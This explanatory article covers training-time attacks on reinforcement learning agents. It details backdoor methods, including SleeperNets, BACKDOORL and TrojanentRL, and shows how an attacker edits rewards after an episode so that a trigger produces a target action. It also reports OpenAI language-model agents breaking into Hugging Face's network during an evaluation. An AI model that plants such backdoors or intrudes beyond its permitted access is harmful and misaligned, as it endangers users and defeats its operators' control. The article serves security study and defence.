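# Training-time attacks on reinforcement learning in safety-critical systems

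## What is a training-time attack on a reinforcement learning system?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for the results, without being shown the right answers. Each action also leads to a new situation, and over thousands or millions of steps the agent settles on the behaviour that brings the most reward. The agent's policy is the rule it learns for choosing an action based on what it observes. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Atari games and control robots, and they are applying the method to self-driving cars, warehouse robots, stock trading and the defence of computer networks.

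A training-time attack is any deliberate change to the data, rewards, environment or software used to train an agent's policy. The agent learns its policy mostly from the experience it collects, so a person who can alter that experience can alter the policy. In some attacks, the agent's behavior changes only when a signal chosen by the attacker appears.

### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. A state, written s, describes the situation at one moment, such as the position and speed of a car. The agent picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend on s and a, and gives the agent a reward r. The record of one step, (s, a, r, s′), is called a transition. In many tasks the agent receives only an observation, such as a camera image, instead of the full state, so an attacker can falsify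 the image without changing the road.

The agent's goal is to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards it collects over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever and γ is 0.9, its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If γ is 0.99, the return is 100. An attacker who wants another action to look better than the one that leads to these rewards has to make its return exceed 10 or 100, and a single extra point of reward is not enough.

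Two functions turn returns into a guide for action. V(s) is the return the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy from there. Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in s and follows its policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, Q satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q∗(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max Q∗(s′, a′) ]

R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, E is the average over the states s′ that may follow, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the best next action. An agent that has Q∗ needs no further planning because it can simply take the action with the highest value in each state.

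Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with five cells in a column. The agent can move up or down, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The top and bottom cells end the episode, and only the bottom one gives a reward, of 1. Moving down is worth 1 from the cell just above the bottom, 0.9 from the next cell up, and 0.81 from the one above that. In Murphy's sample run, the agent learns these values one per episode, in that order. The reward spreads back one cell at a time from the end, and a false reward would spread the same way.

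### One cycle of training

Training repeats four steps. First, the agent acts, mostly following its current policy but sometimes choosing actions at random, because it cannot learn the value of an action it never tries. Second, the training software stores the resulting transitions.

Third, the learning algorithm estimates values from the stored records. It can wait for the end of an episode and add up the rewards that actually came in, which is Monte Carlo estimation. Or it can use a single transition and its own earlier estimate of what follows, which is temporal-difference learning:

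V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The bracketed term is the gap between the old estimate and the new evidence, and the learning rate η sets how much of that gap to close. Fourth, the algorithm updates the policy, in modern systems by adjusting the parameters of a neural network, so that actions with higher estimated returns become more likely. The agent then uses the new policy to collect the next round of experience, so a distortion in one cycle also affects which situations the agent meets in the next.

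Two algorithms that treat stored experience differently recur throughout the literature on attacks. One is the deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. DQN keeps transitions in a large memory called a replay buffer and learns Q from random samples of it, which mix old and recent records. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) note an advantage of this in *Prioritized Experience Replay*: a rare experience can be used for more than one update.

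Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) presented in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, collects a batch of data with the current policy and makes several passes over it. It then discards the batch and collects another (*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

A false record can therefore influence a DQN agent for as long as it stays in the buffer, while an attacker on standard PPO has to keep supplying new ones. The contrast is not absolute, because PPO may also gain from older samples. *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) is part of ongoing research into when it does.

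No step in the cycle checks where a record came from. Murphy notes that Q-learning, the method underneath DQN, can learn from any source of transitions, including older versions of the policy and the logs of an existing system that does not use reinforcement learning. This makes it data-efficient, but also means that a forged transition in the right format counts as much as a real one. An attacker can insert the forgery while the episode is running (an inner-loop attack) or in the stored record afterwards (an outer-loop attack).

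### Attacks during training and attacks on a finished policy

An attacker can also target the finished policy instead of its training. In an evasion attack, the policy stays fixed and the attacker alters its inputs, typically by making small changes to an image or sensor reading that are computed to provoke a bad action. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, list three drawbacks. The attacker has to solve a computationally demanding optimisation problem while the system is running, a disturbance that works on one observation often fails on another, and many disturbances are so precise that delivering them takes direct access to the agent's sensors. Other attacks at this stage alter the agent's surroundings or change the commands on their way to a robot's motors.

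In a training-time attack, the attacker needs access and does most of the work before deployment, and the attack then affects every system that runs a copy of the policy. If the attack planted a hidden response to a signal, somebody still has to present the signal, but it is a fixed pattern that doesn't need to be computed again. This comparison with attacks on deployed systems comes from researchers who design training-time attacks, and it probably overstates the advantages of their approach a little, since breaking into a training run can be harder than putting something in front of a camera.

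The boundary between the two stages is also not always clear. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), a paper on defending against hidden triggers, mentions an attack that edits the parameters of an already trained policy without using any data. The resulting policy resembles one produced by a training-time attack, even though the attacker did not interfere with training.

### What the attacker is after

The crudest attacks aim to degrade the agent's performance in general. In the five-cell column, an attacker could do this by scrambling the recorded rewards, so that the value estimates carry no information and the agent wanders. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) describes such attacks as often immediately evident. A developer who sees a poor score does not deploy the policy, so the attack mostly wastes the developer's time and computing power.

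In a policy-replacement attack, the attacker wants the agent to follow a particular policy in ordinary conditions. Suppose the attacker changes the reward for reaching the top cell of the column to 2. Moving up is now worth 2 from the highest of the three middle cells, 1.8 from the next and 1.62 from the lowest. In each cell, this is more than moving down is worth, so the agent learns to move up instead of down. The training log shows high scores because it records the attacker's rewards. A developer who tests the agent in a clean copy of the environment will notice the problem, because the agent will score zero. In real tasks the attack can be harder to detect, since the attacker may choose a policy that scores well and differs from the intended one only in some respect that the reward does not capture.

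The name "policy replacement" comes from Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, who adopted it because earlier work had called these attacks "poisoning". The meaning of "poisoning" still varies. *Fox in the Henhouse* uses it only for attacks that degrade overall performance, while most authors use it for any change to training data or feedback that steers the learner toward what the attacker wants, with or without a trigger.

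The third aim is to plant a backdoor, a trained behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. The agent in the column would always walk down to the goal unless a certain mark appeared in its observation, in which case it would walk up. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) credits Kiourti and colleagues with the first study of backdoors in deep reinforcement learning, in 2019.

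Triggers vary with what the agent observes. In the *SleeperNets* experiments, the trigger for agents that learn from images was a six-by-six-pixel checkerboard at the top of the frame. For a simulated car with distance sensors, it was a set of readings that indicated a vase on each of the car's four sides, in an environment that contains only one vase. A trigger can also be a sequence of events. *Plan2Cleanse* describes work in two-player games where an opponent's series of moves activates the behaviour.

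The attacker usually wants the agent to respond to the trigger with a specific target action. In a highway task where the agent must merge left to let another vehicle in, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea chose "merge right". A backdoor has to meet two conflicting demands. The agent must take the target action whenever the trigger appears, whatever the consequences, and must otherwise learn its task about as well as an agent that had not been attacked. How the attacker meets these demands depends on their access. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) distinguishes attackers who control the training process from those who can only poison the training data.

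### How researchers measure an attack

The poisoning rate, β, is the share of training steps in which the attacker inserts the trigger or makes other changes. At a β of 0.5 per cent, the attacker alters 5,000 steps in a training run of a million. The attacker chooses β and has reason to keep it low, since this leaves more of the original task intact and gives a defender fewer altered steps to find.

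The attack success rate is how often the agent takes the target action when the trigger is present. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues measured it by generating an ordinary episode, adding the trigger to every observation, and calculating the probability that the agent would choose the target action. The rate needs to be compared with a baseline, because an agent with no backdoor that chooses each of five actions equally often would score 20 per cent. When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the agent can't be expected to match the target exactly, so researchers measure the distance between its action and the target instead.

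Benign return is the return the trained policy earns when no trigger is present. Rathbun and colleagues report it as a percentage of what an unpoisoned agent earns. Benign return and attack success rate need to be judged together. In their comparison, one earlier attack left the highway agent's benign return at 100 per cent, but the trigger worked only 0.2 per cent of the time, so there was effectively no backdoor. Another reached a success rate of 73 per cent on a car-racing game but cut the benign return to 26.6 per cent, which any developer would notice.

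The poisoning rate drives both. With the authors' own attack on the highway task, the averages over three training runs were:

| Poisoning rate (β) | Attack success rate | Benign return, relative to a clean agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.25% | 95.1% | 98.8% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 99.1% |
| 5% | 99.9% | 77.4% |

The attack's success rate rose from almost zero to almost 100 per cent as poisoning increased from 0.1 to 0.25 per cent. Poisoning at 5 per cent did not raise it further and reduced performance on the ordinary task, although the runs varied so much at that level that 77.4 is a rough figure.

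A high success rate also doesn't mean that an attack does much harm. In a Bitcoin-trading simulation, the target action was to bet everything on a fall in the price, during years when the price mostly rose. The trigger worked, but according to the study, the agent could correct its mistake the next day, so each activation risked only one day's price change. The same success rate could be far more harmful in a car at speed, where the agent may not have time to correct a mistake.

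### Three meanings of "stealthy"

Papers on these attacks nearly always call them stealthy, a word that can refer to the policy, the training data or the attacker's access. Most papers measure only how stealthy the policy is.

In the first sense, the policy tests normally. Researchers compare the value of the poisoned policy with that of a clean one, state by state, in the honest environment. The stealthier attack is the one with the smaller average gap:

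average over s of | V_poisoned(s) − V_clean(s) |

Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* and point out that many earlier papers do too. It reflects real practice, because developers often look at test scores before deployment. But an average score can hide a large loss in a few rare states, and a test without the trigger will not expose a backdoor, however long it runs.

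In the second sense, an attack is stealthy if the training data look normal. An attack can be perfectly stealthy in the first sense and still fail in this one. The 2025 paper by Rathbun and colleagues gives an example from the Atari game Qbert, where rewards normally lie between 0 and 1. Two earlier attacks, one of them the group's own, inserted rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. A developer could write a one-line rule that flags any reward outside the possible range, which would catch such values with no false alarms. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that the most relevant definition of stealth depends on the application. They adopt the usual one, based on return, but also require their own attack to keep its rewards within the natural range.

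Triggers can also reveal an attack. The mathematical guarantees for these attacks generally assume that a triggered observation never occurs naturally. Four vases in a world with one vase meet that assumption, but they also look anomalous to anyone who inspects the stored observations. A low poisoning rate makes altered records harder to find by chance, but each one still looks just as unusual.

In the third sense, the attacker's access leaves few traces. The papers mostly state assumptions about this access and seldom test them. *SleeperNets* assumes that the attacker has infiltrated the machine on which the agent trains. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues observe that attacks on stored experience often require malware that can read and write the machine's memory. A security team might find this malware even if it knows nothing about reinforcement learning. The researchers instead study a malicious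 simulator that a developer downloads and installs voluntarily. That attacker does not need to break in, so there may be no intrusion to detect, but the altered code is on the developer's own disk, where a careful reader could find it.

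## Where could a compromised policy do serious harm?

How much harm a compromised policy can do depends on what it controls and on what else could stop a bad action. Papers on training-time attacks often open by describing critical applications. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun et al.) describes the growing use of reinforcement learning in "real-world, safety-critical applications". *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks* (Rathbun et al.) lists automated cyber defence, self-driving vehicles, warehouse robots and the coordination of space traffic.

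The paper cites academic sources as support, including a survey of driving research and a review of work on cyber defence. Surveys like these show that researchers are working on an application, but not that an operator has put a learned policy in charge of a vehicle or a network. The paper's own experiments use Atari games, a simulated computer network and a simplified driving task.

### Where reinforcement learning is in use

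Language-model agents are the clearest case of reinforcement learning in everyday use. The companies that sell these agents train them this way to follow instructions, write software and run commands on a user's computer.

Physical uses are narrower. Boston Dynamics has added a learned component to the walking controller of Spot, the four-legged robot it sells for industrial inspection. Learned policies have controlled the cooling of commercial buildings in live trials, and a drone flown by a learned policy has beaten champion human pilots on a course prepared in advance. In medicine, researchers have mostly derived treatment policies from old hospital records and tested them on other old records rather than on patients.

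Work on warehouse coordination, communication networks and automated cyber defence has also relied heavily on simulation. Driving is the hardest to place, because driving companies publish research on reinforcement learning but seldom disclose which decisions their cars make with it on the road. This ordering is rough, since companies may use reinforcement learning more widely than their publications show.

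### What one wrong action could cause

*Beware Untrusted Simulators*, by Rathbun and colleagues, includes a small-scale driving example in which a wheeled robot had to cross an intersection without hitting another robot. When the trigger appeared, the robot took the target action, "accelerate", and crashed.

In a full-sized car, the harm would depend largely on how long the wrong action lasted. Suppose the policy chooses an action ten times a second and the car can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. One wrong action adds 0.3 metres per second, or about 1 km/h, and the next correct action can undo it. If the trigger stays in view for two seconds, the car gains about 22 km/h and travels 6 metres further than it would have at a steady speed. At a junction, that can put it in front of crossing traffic.

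An emergency braking system with its own sensors and software could still intervene, because the backdoor is only in the policy. But the system would have to stop a faster car in a shorter distance, and it offers no protection if the policy can override it.

An automated cyber defender monitors a computer network and chooses actions such as isolating or resetting a machine. A backdoor could make it ignore an infected machine during a break-in, or disconnect a healthy server that a hospital depends on. Requiring a person to approve the isolation of critical machines would prevent the wrongful disconnection but slow the response to real attacks.

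Ignoring the infected machine would not by itself give attackers control of the network, because access controls work whether or not a detector raises an alarm. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, access controls refused 84 operations against stores of credentials and keys, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The intruders still read one secret object that contained 136 keys.

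Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that attackers moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The repairs it lists include an alert that reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Where people respond more slowly than that, a defending agent that raises no alerts for a few hours could make a large difference to the harm done.

Language-model agents broke into Hugging Face's network. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models had acted inside the network and called the event a security incident during model evaluation. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events from the attack.

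A backdoored agent that holds its user's passwords might need only one command to do serious harm. It could delete the backups or send a key to a stranger before anyone read the log. A self-driving car can recover from a brief mistake, but nobody can recall a leaked key, although its owner can cancel it. The best safeguard is to limit the agent's permissions, because an agent without permission to delete backups can't delete them, whatever it learned in training.

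### What widens exposure

Practitioners often use outside simulators or rented cloud machines, as Rathbun and colleagues note, so they have to trust the suppliers. One altered simulator can affect every team that installs it. Renting a machine gives the cloud provider, and anyone who breaks into the provider's systems, access to the training run.

Shared datasets can do damage even if no agent learns from them. The Hugging Face intrusion began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the platform's processing software to run code on one of its machines. Such an attack does not depend on the values recorded in the dataset, so a developer who checks only for suspicious rewards or observations would miss it.

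Downloading a policy or other model adds the risk that somebody has replaced the file. Trend Micro, a security company, found more than 8,000 exposed container registries, which are online stores for packaged software. About 70 per cent allowed write access, and the company counted 1,453 AI models that attackers could have exploited. These figures count opportunities for tampering, not models that anyone is known to have altered, although Trend Micro says its related case study is based on a "real-world data poisoning attack".

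A system that keeps learning after release lets users influence its training without breaking into it. The standard example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter. In 2016, users coordinated to feed Tay offensive material, and its replies became more offensive, according to an early list of attacks on AI mirrored by Hack Liberty. The list does not identify Tay as a reinforcement learning system, but a policy that kept updating from public interactions would have the same weakness.

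### The record of real incidents

A limited search found no confirmed case of anyone poisoning a reinforcement learning policy outside a laboratory. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because developers can't report a backdoor they haven't noticed.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI that grades each technique by the evidence for its use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that uses these grades to separate emerging threats from mature ones.

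PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that reproduces ATLAS entries, lists training-data poisoning as "realized", the top grade. But the entry covers AI models in general, so a poisoned chatbot or image classifier would be enough to earn that grade. The entry provides no evidence that an attacker has poisoned a reinforcement learning policy.

However, attackers have broken into many of the machines that run AI workloads. Ray is an open-source framework that spreads such work, including reinforcement learning, across many computers. Anyone who could reach a Ray dashboard over the network could submit a job to the cluster without authorisation. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, considered this a feature and told users to run Ray only in controlled networks, but many users exposed it to the internet.

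MITRE's *ShadowRay* dates the first known campaign against Ray clusters from September 2023 to March 2024, with targets in education, cryptocurrency and biopharma. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* reports that investigators found cryptocurrency miners, stolen password hashes and exposed database credentials. They also found access tokens for Hugging Face accounts that would have let an attacker overwrite a company's existing models. An attacker who did this could attack everyone who downloads those models.

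It is unconfirmed whether the attackers altered any models. The OECD's *Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks* (2024), an incident record that draws on news coverage, lists tampering with AI models among their actions. But Oligo Security, which investigated the compromised machines, claimed only that an attacker could infect models during training.

In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) reported more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first investigation. They confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised, and some of the servers were decoys that security researchers had set up to attract attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz work for Oligo, which sells protection against such attacks, so they have a commercial interest in the size of the threat.

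Lumelsky and Elbaz found that the new attackers mined cryptocurrency, stole credentials and used the captured machines to attack other targets. The attackers kept processor use to about 60 per cent to avoid attention, and hid their use of graphics chips from Ray's monitoring. One server gave access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz describe models the attackers could have stolen, but report no altered models or training data.

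In the Ray campaigns, intruders ran their own code on badly configured clusters and sometimes stayed for months. This makes it more credible that attackers could get the access outer-loop attacks require, at least on clusters like these. The intruders apparently preferred cryptocurrency mining, which pays immediately and requires no knowledge of the victim's model.

The Hugging Face break-in also gave intruders access that they could have used for poisoning. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face reported that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and that it had checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. It was still assessing whether the intruders had reached customer data.

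By the end of the month, Hugging Face had published a much longer account. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted it with OpenAI's brief update. According to *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents had accessed five customer datasets that appeared to hold challenges and solutions from tests of hacking skill. The intrusion affected no other customer-facing models or datasets.

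Besides those five datasets, the agents reached an internal database and a small set of source-code repositories. Dubach points out that they also obtained write permissions, so they may have been able to alter material as well as read it. Hugging Face found no evidence that they altered training data or a model, but that is weaker assurance than comparing every file with a trusted copy would give.

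### Are ordinary failures the larger risk?

A sceptic could argue from this record that training-time attacks deserve little attention. Researchers built the documented backdoors in reinforcement learning policies, mostly in games and simulators. Criminals who controlled real AI clusters used them to mine cryptocurrency. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did a great deal of damage without any known poisoning. A policy can also fail without an attacker, because its simulator was inaccurate or its reward left something out. On this view, a team with a limited budget should spend it on better testing and on closing its servers to the public.

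For most teams, sceptics are probably right that an exposed server or a badly chosen reward is more likely than a backdoor. Either of those requires only a mistake, while a useful backdoor requires an attacker with access, some expertise and a reason to wait. Counting incidents can't settle the comparison, because a backdoor that never activates doesn't cause one.

The argument is weaker for testing. Suppose an accidental fault appears at random about once every 1,000 hours. In 3,000 hours of representative testing, developers have roughly a 95 per cent chance of seeing it (1 − e⁻³ ≈ 0.95). The same testing would not reveal a backdoor if its trigger never appeared. An attacker can also present the trigger to many copies of a policy at once, when the wrong action will do the most harm, whereas independent accidents are usually spread out over time.

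A low probability of attack is less reassuring when a policy controls a fast or irreversible process and no independent system can stop it. Far fewer policies fit that description than the applications listed in attack papers suggest.

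## At which points can an attacker reach the training process?

An attacker has to control some part of the training system to change what a policy learns. Outsiders wrote much of the software in a typical system, and sometimes another company runs the whole system.

### Following one step through the pipeline

An attacker who shares the agent's surroundings can influence its experience without tampering with a computer. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, point out that a driver can change what another car's camera records but can't make a landmark disappear. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers an attacker who controls only a second agent in the environment and uses that agent's behaviour to change the victim's transitions and rewards.

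When an agent learns from its users, the users are part of the environment. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) gives the example of a recommender system, where users can falsify the reward with fake clicks or the state by, for instance, putting a false age on a teenager's profile. Language-model agents learn from text that strangers may have written. In one scenario in *Malice in Agentland* (2025), the attacker plants a trigger in something the agent will read, next to instructions for a malicious action. The agent follows the instructions while collecting training examples, so its record pairs the trigger with that action.

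A simulator's supplier has more control, because the simulator produces every state and determines what each action leads to, but the supplier often has no access to the reward. MuJoCo and PyBullet, two physics simulators common in robotics research, receive actions and return states, as Rathbun and colleagues explain in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*. The reward depends on the task, which the supplier doesn't know. The same simulated arm could learn to stack blocks or throw a ball, and the developer's own code calculates the reward for either task from the arm's positions and speeds. The supplier can still influence the reward indirectly by returning false positions, but has to guess the formula. The paper's Daze attack plants a backdoor without reading or changing any rewards.

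This limit doesn't apply to every environment. An Atari game produces both the picture and the score, so someone who supplies a tampered game can change both. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) gives this power to its weaker attacker, who builds or tampers with the environment. The limit is also partly a matter of convention, because a simulator installed as a library usually runs with the same permissions as the rest of the training program. Malicious code inside the simulator could therefore search memory for the rewards. That code would have to be written to fit the victim's program, and it would look much less like physics code to anyone who read it.

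An attacker who reaches the reward calculation can set the reward directly. This usually requires access to the developer's code or computer, but a few user accounts may be enough if the reward comes from clicks or ratings.

The finished record then goes into a buffer, where an attacker can read whole episodes and change any part of them. In Q-Incept, Rathbun and colleagues alter stored actions after the episode, so the agent learns from actions it never took. Such edits can sometimes be detected. PPO stores the probability that the policy gave to each chosen action, and if someone later changes the action or the observation, recalculating the probability will usually give a different number. A developer could check for this mismatch before each update, but the check could miss the edit if the attacker had also changed the stored probability.

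An attacker may be able to read much more than they can alter. In *Execute Order 66* (2022), the attacker can read the parameters of the victim's neural network but makes only small changes to a small share of the observations. Sun and colleagues also consider an attacker who can't read the parameters and has to estimate the policy from the experience they intercept.

In offline reinforcement learning, the training records come from a file, so an attacker who contributes to that file may not need access to the developer's network. An attacker can also reach training indirectly through library components, because a developer who installs a corrupted buffer or environment wrapper runs the attacker's code inside the training program.

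A contractor who trains the whole policy has the most control. Kiourti and colleagues call an outsourced trainer their strong attacker, but assume it can change only the states, actions and rewards passing between agent and environment. A real contractor could also change the learning algorithm and the design of the network. A company that supplies a pretrained model for further training has similar control over the training it does itself, but not over what the customer does next.

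| Entry point | What the attacker can read | What the attacker can alter | What the attacker must first compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors or environment | What happens around the agent, or the sensor signal | Observations and events, and sometimes rewards | A sensor, a user account, or simply a place in the agent's surroundings |
| Simulator | Actions and simulated states, but often not rewards | Observations and the effects of actions | The simulator's code, or the developer's trust in its supplier |
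| Reward calculation | The states and actions that determine the reward | Rewards | The developer's reward code, or the source of the feedback |
| Stored experience | Complete episodes | Stored observations, actions and rewards | The memory or storage of the training machine |
| Recorded dataset | The shared data, or only the attacker's own contribution | Records, before training begins | The dataset's publisher, or its process for accepting contributions |
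| Library component | Whatever passes through the component | The same data, and possibly more of the program | The library's code or the channel that distributes it |
| Contractor | Everything in the training run | Everything, including the final policy | Nothing technical, if the contractor is the attacker |

The table describes typical access. An attacker may also combine entry points, for instance by using a corrupted library to break into the training machine.

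### What hindsight adds to an attack

An inner-loop attacker has to decide what to alter while the episode is running. An outer-loop attacker waits until it ends.

Suppose a warehouse robot needs three forward moves to deliver a parcel. The first two earn nothing and the third earns 10. If the robot stops at any point, the episode ends with no reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving forward is worth 8.1 at the first step, 9 at the second and 10 at the third. An attacker wants the robot to stop whenever it sees a red mark, and can add the mark to one observation per episode.

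An inner-loop attacker adds the mark to the camera image at step two, and the robot moves forward anyway. The attacker has to set the reward immediately and, like Kiourti and colleagues, uses a fixed +1 for the target action and −1 for any other. The robot then delivers the parcel and earns its 10. Its return for moving forward at the mark is −1 + 9 = 8, while stopping would have earned only 1, so it learns to ignore the mark. Fixed rewards of +5 and −5 would have worked, because −5 + 9 = 4 is less than 5, but at step two the attacker doesn't know what the robot will earn later.

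An outer-loop attacker waits until the robot finishes, then reads the record and finds the reward of 10 at step three. The attacker then adds the mark to the stored image from step two and changes that step's reward to −9. This cancels the later reward and brings the return for moving forward to 0, so stopping at the mark, with a reward of 1, is now the better choice.

This edit also lowers the return for the unmarked first step from 8.1 to 0, so the robot might learn not to set out at all. The outer-loop attacker can correct this by adding 8.1 to the first step's reward, but an inner-loop attacker can't, because the learner has already received that reward. SleeperNets relies on corrections of this kind.

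Waiting until the episode ends also has a disadvantage, because the robot chose its action from the clean image, before the attacker added the mark. The record will show the robot stopping at the mark only if it happened to stop at a step that the attacker later marked. Inner-loop attackers who control actions can produce such examples whenever they want. Kiourti and colleagues' strong attacker forces the target action in half of the poisoned steps and a different action in the other half.

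Rathbun and colleagues tested how much hindsight helps an attacker on their highway-merging task, with SleeperNets restricted to fixed rewards for triggered steps. At a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent, SleeperNets succeeded almost every time with rewards of +20 and −20. A version of TrojDRL, which works in the inner loop, succeeded 57 per cent of the time with rewards twice as large, and the agent's ordinary return fell by about 10 per cent. The comparison covers only one task, with three training runs per attack, and TrojDRL's success rate varied widely between runs.

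An attacker who waits to see a batch of experience before altering it still can't see what the agent will collect after its next update, as Sun and colleagues point out. Their method, published four years before SleeperNets, already altered batches between collection and update, but to degrade or replace a policy rather than to plant a backdoor. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that an attack that needs the whole training batch is infeasible when the agent updates at every step, because the attacker can't go back and corrupt data that the agent has already used.

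### Does an outer-loop attack need more access?

In the 2024 SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues wrote that an outer-loop attack needs "the same level of adversarial access" as an inner-loop attack. They repeated the claim in their 2025 paper on Q-Incept. The 2026 paper on malicious simulators, also led by Rathbun, says that outer-loop attacks often require malware with direct access to the memory of the victim's machine.

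The two claims assume different attackers. The SleeperNets attacker has already broken into the training machine and can read each step as it happens. The finished episode is on the same machine, so the attacker can wait for it without further access.

An attacker who supplies a malicious simulator can reach the training process without breaking into it. The simulator's code handles one step at a time and may never receive a reward. It could log past states and actions and use them in later steps, but it can't alter an observation it has already returned. Doing that would require access to the stored experience, and so probably a second compromise.

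The 2026 version is more accurate as a general statement. The 2024 version holds for attackers already on the training machine, and probably for contractors and cloud providers, but it leaves out people who can carry out an inner-loop attack from outside. This matters when comparing results, because part of an outer-loop attack's higher success rate may come from access that a simulator's supplier doesn't have.

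### BACKDOORL: when the attacker trains the policy

Wang and colleagues studied competitive two-player games between simulated robots. Their attacker is a malicious developer who trains a policy for a customer or offers one for download. The customer can check the program for suspicious code but can't find a backdoor by inspecting a neural network's parameters. The opponent triggers the backdoor through its actions, so nobody has to alter the victim's observations after deployment.

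The developer begins by training a policy to lose quickly. They hold the opponent's policy fixed and reverse the victim's reward R, with a constant penalty c for every step that the game continues:

maximise the sum over t of γᵗ(c − Rₜ), where c is negative

The losing policy has to fail quickly because the final policy must remember the trigger after it has disappeared. Wang and colleagues used an LSTM, a neural network that carries information from one step to the next but gradually loses it. In a race between two-legged robots, the losing policy failed after an average of 54 steps, compared with 110 for a robot that did nothing.

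The developer then writes a simple program that follows a winning policy until the trigger appears and the losing policy afterwards. This switch would be easy to find in the code, so the developer uses the program only to generate example games for the LSTM to imitate. The examples don't include the variable that records whether the trigger has appeared, so the LSTM has to learn to detect the trigger from the opponent's movements.

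The trigger in the main experiments was an opponent that stood still for a short time. The results, from 1,000 games in each environment, were:

| Game | Wins, clean agent | Wins, backdoored agent without trigger | Wins, backdoored agent with trigger | Ties with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, four-legged | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% | 2.4% |
| Run to Goal, two-legged | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% | 69.3% |
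| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% | 0.0% |
| Sumo | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% | 54.7% |

The trigger reduced the victim's wins by 17 to 37 percentage points, but it didn't always make the victim lose. In the two-legged race, losses fell from 52.2 to 20.8 per cent because most games ended in a tie. Wang and colleagues give no figures for a clean agent facing an opponent that stands still, so part of the drop in wins could be a reaction to unusual behaviour, although a motionless opponent ought to be easier to beat.

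The backdoor needed many poisoned examples. In the four-legged race, the victim won 44.2 per cent of triggered games when 10 per cent of the training data was poisoned, and 26.0 per cent when 40 per cent was poisoned. These poisoning rates are far above the fractions of a per cent used in the highway experiments. But a malicious contractor has less need to keep the rate low if the customer never receives the training data.

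Wang and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoor by training the victim further on 1,000 normal games. The victim's win rate against the trigger rose from 23.8 to 39.0 per cent in the four-legged race and by smaller amounts in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo, but fell from 9.9 to 5.0 per cent in the two-legged race. Another 500 rounds of training made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that normal games strengthen the winning behaviour without erasing the losing one, because the trigger seldom appears in normal games.

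### TrojanentRL: a backdoor that returns after retraining

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) describes TrojanentRL, an attack that replaces the rollout buffer, the library component that holds recent experience until the next policy update. When the malicious buffer detects a white pixel pattern in the corner of the image, it changes the reward to favour the target action. Otherwise, it works like a normal buffer. One passage says that the attack doesn't alter actions directly, but the paper's access table says that it modifies them.

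The researchers trained agents for 80 million steps on each of six Atari games and poisoned 0.020 to 0.025 per cent of the samples, or about 16,000 to 20,000 steps. When the trigger appeared, agents took the target action 97 to 100 per cent of the time in Pong, Seaquest and Beam Rider, but only 23 to 31 per cent of the time in Breakout, Qbert and Space Invaders. Breakout normally offers four actions, so an agent choosing at random would take the target action 25 per cent of the time, and the rate with TrojanentRL was 29.9 per cent. The trigger still reduced the agent's score in these three games by 41 to 78 per cent, so it disrupted play without giving the attacker much control.

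The corrupted buffer probably isn't the main reason for the weak results. TrojDRL performed about as badly on the same three games in this comparison, but achieved over 98 per cent on Breakout and Qbert in the SleeperNets experiments, which used a different learning algorithm.
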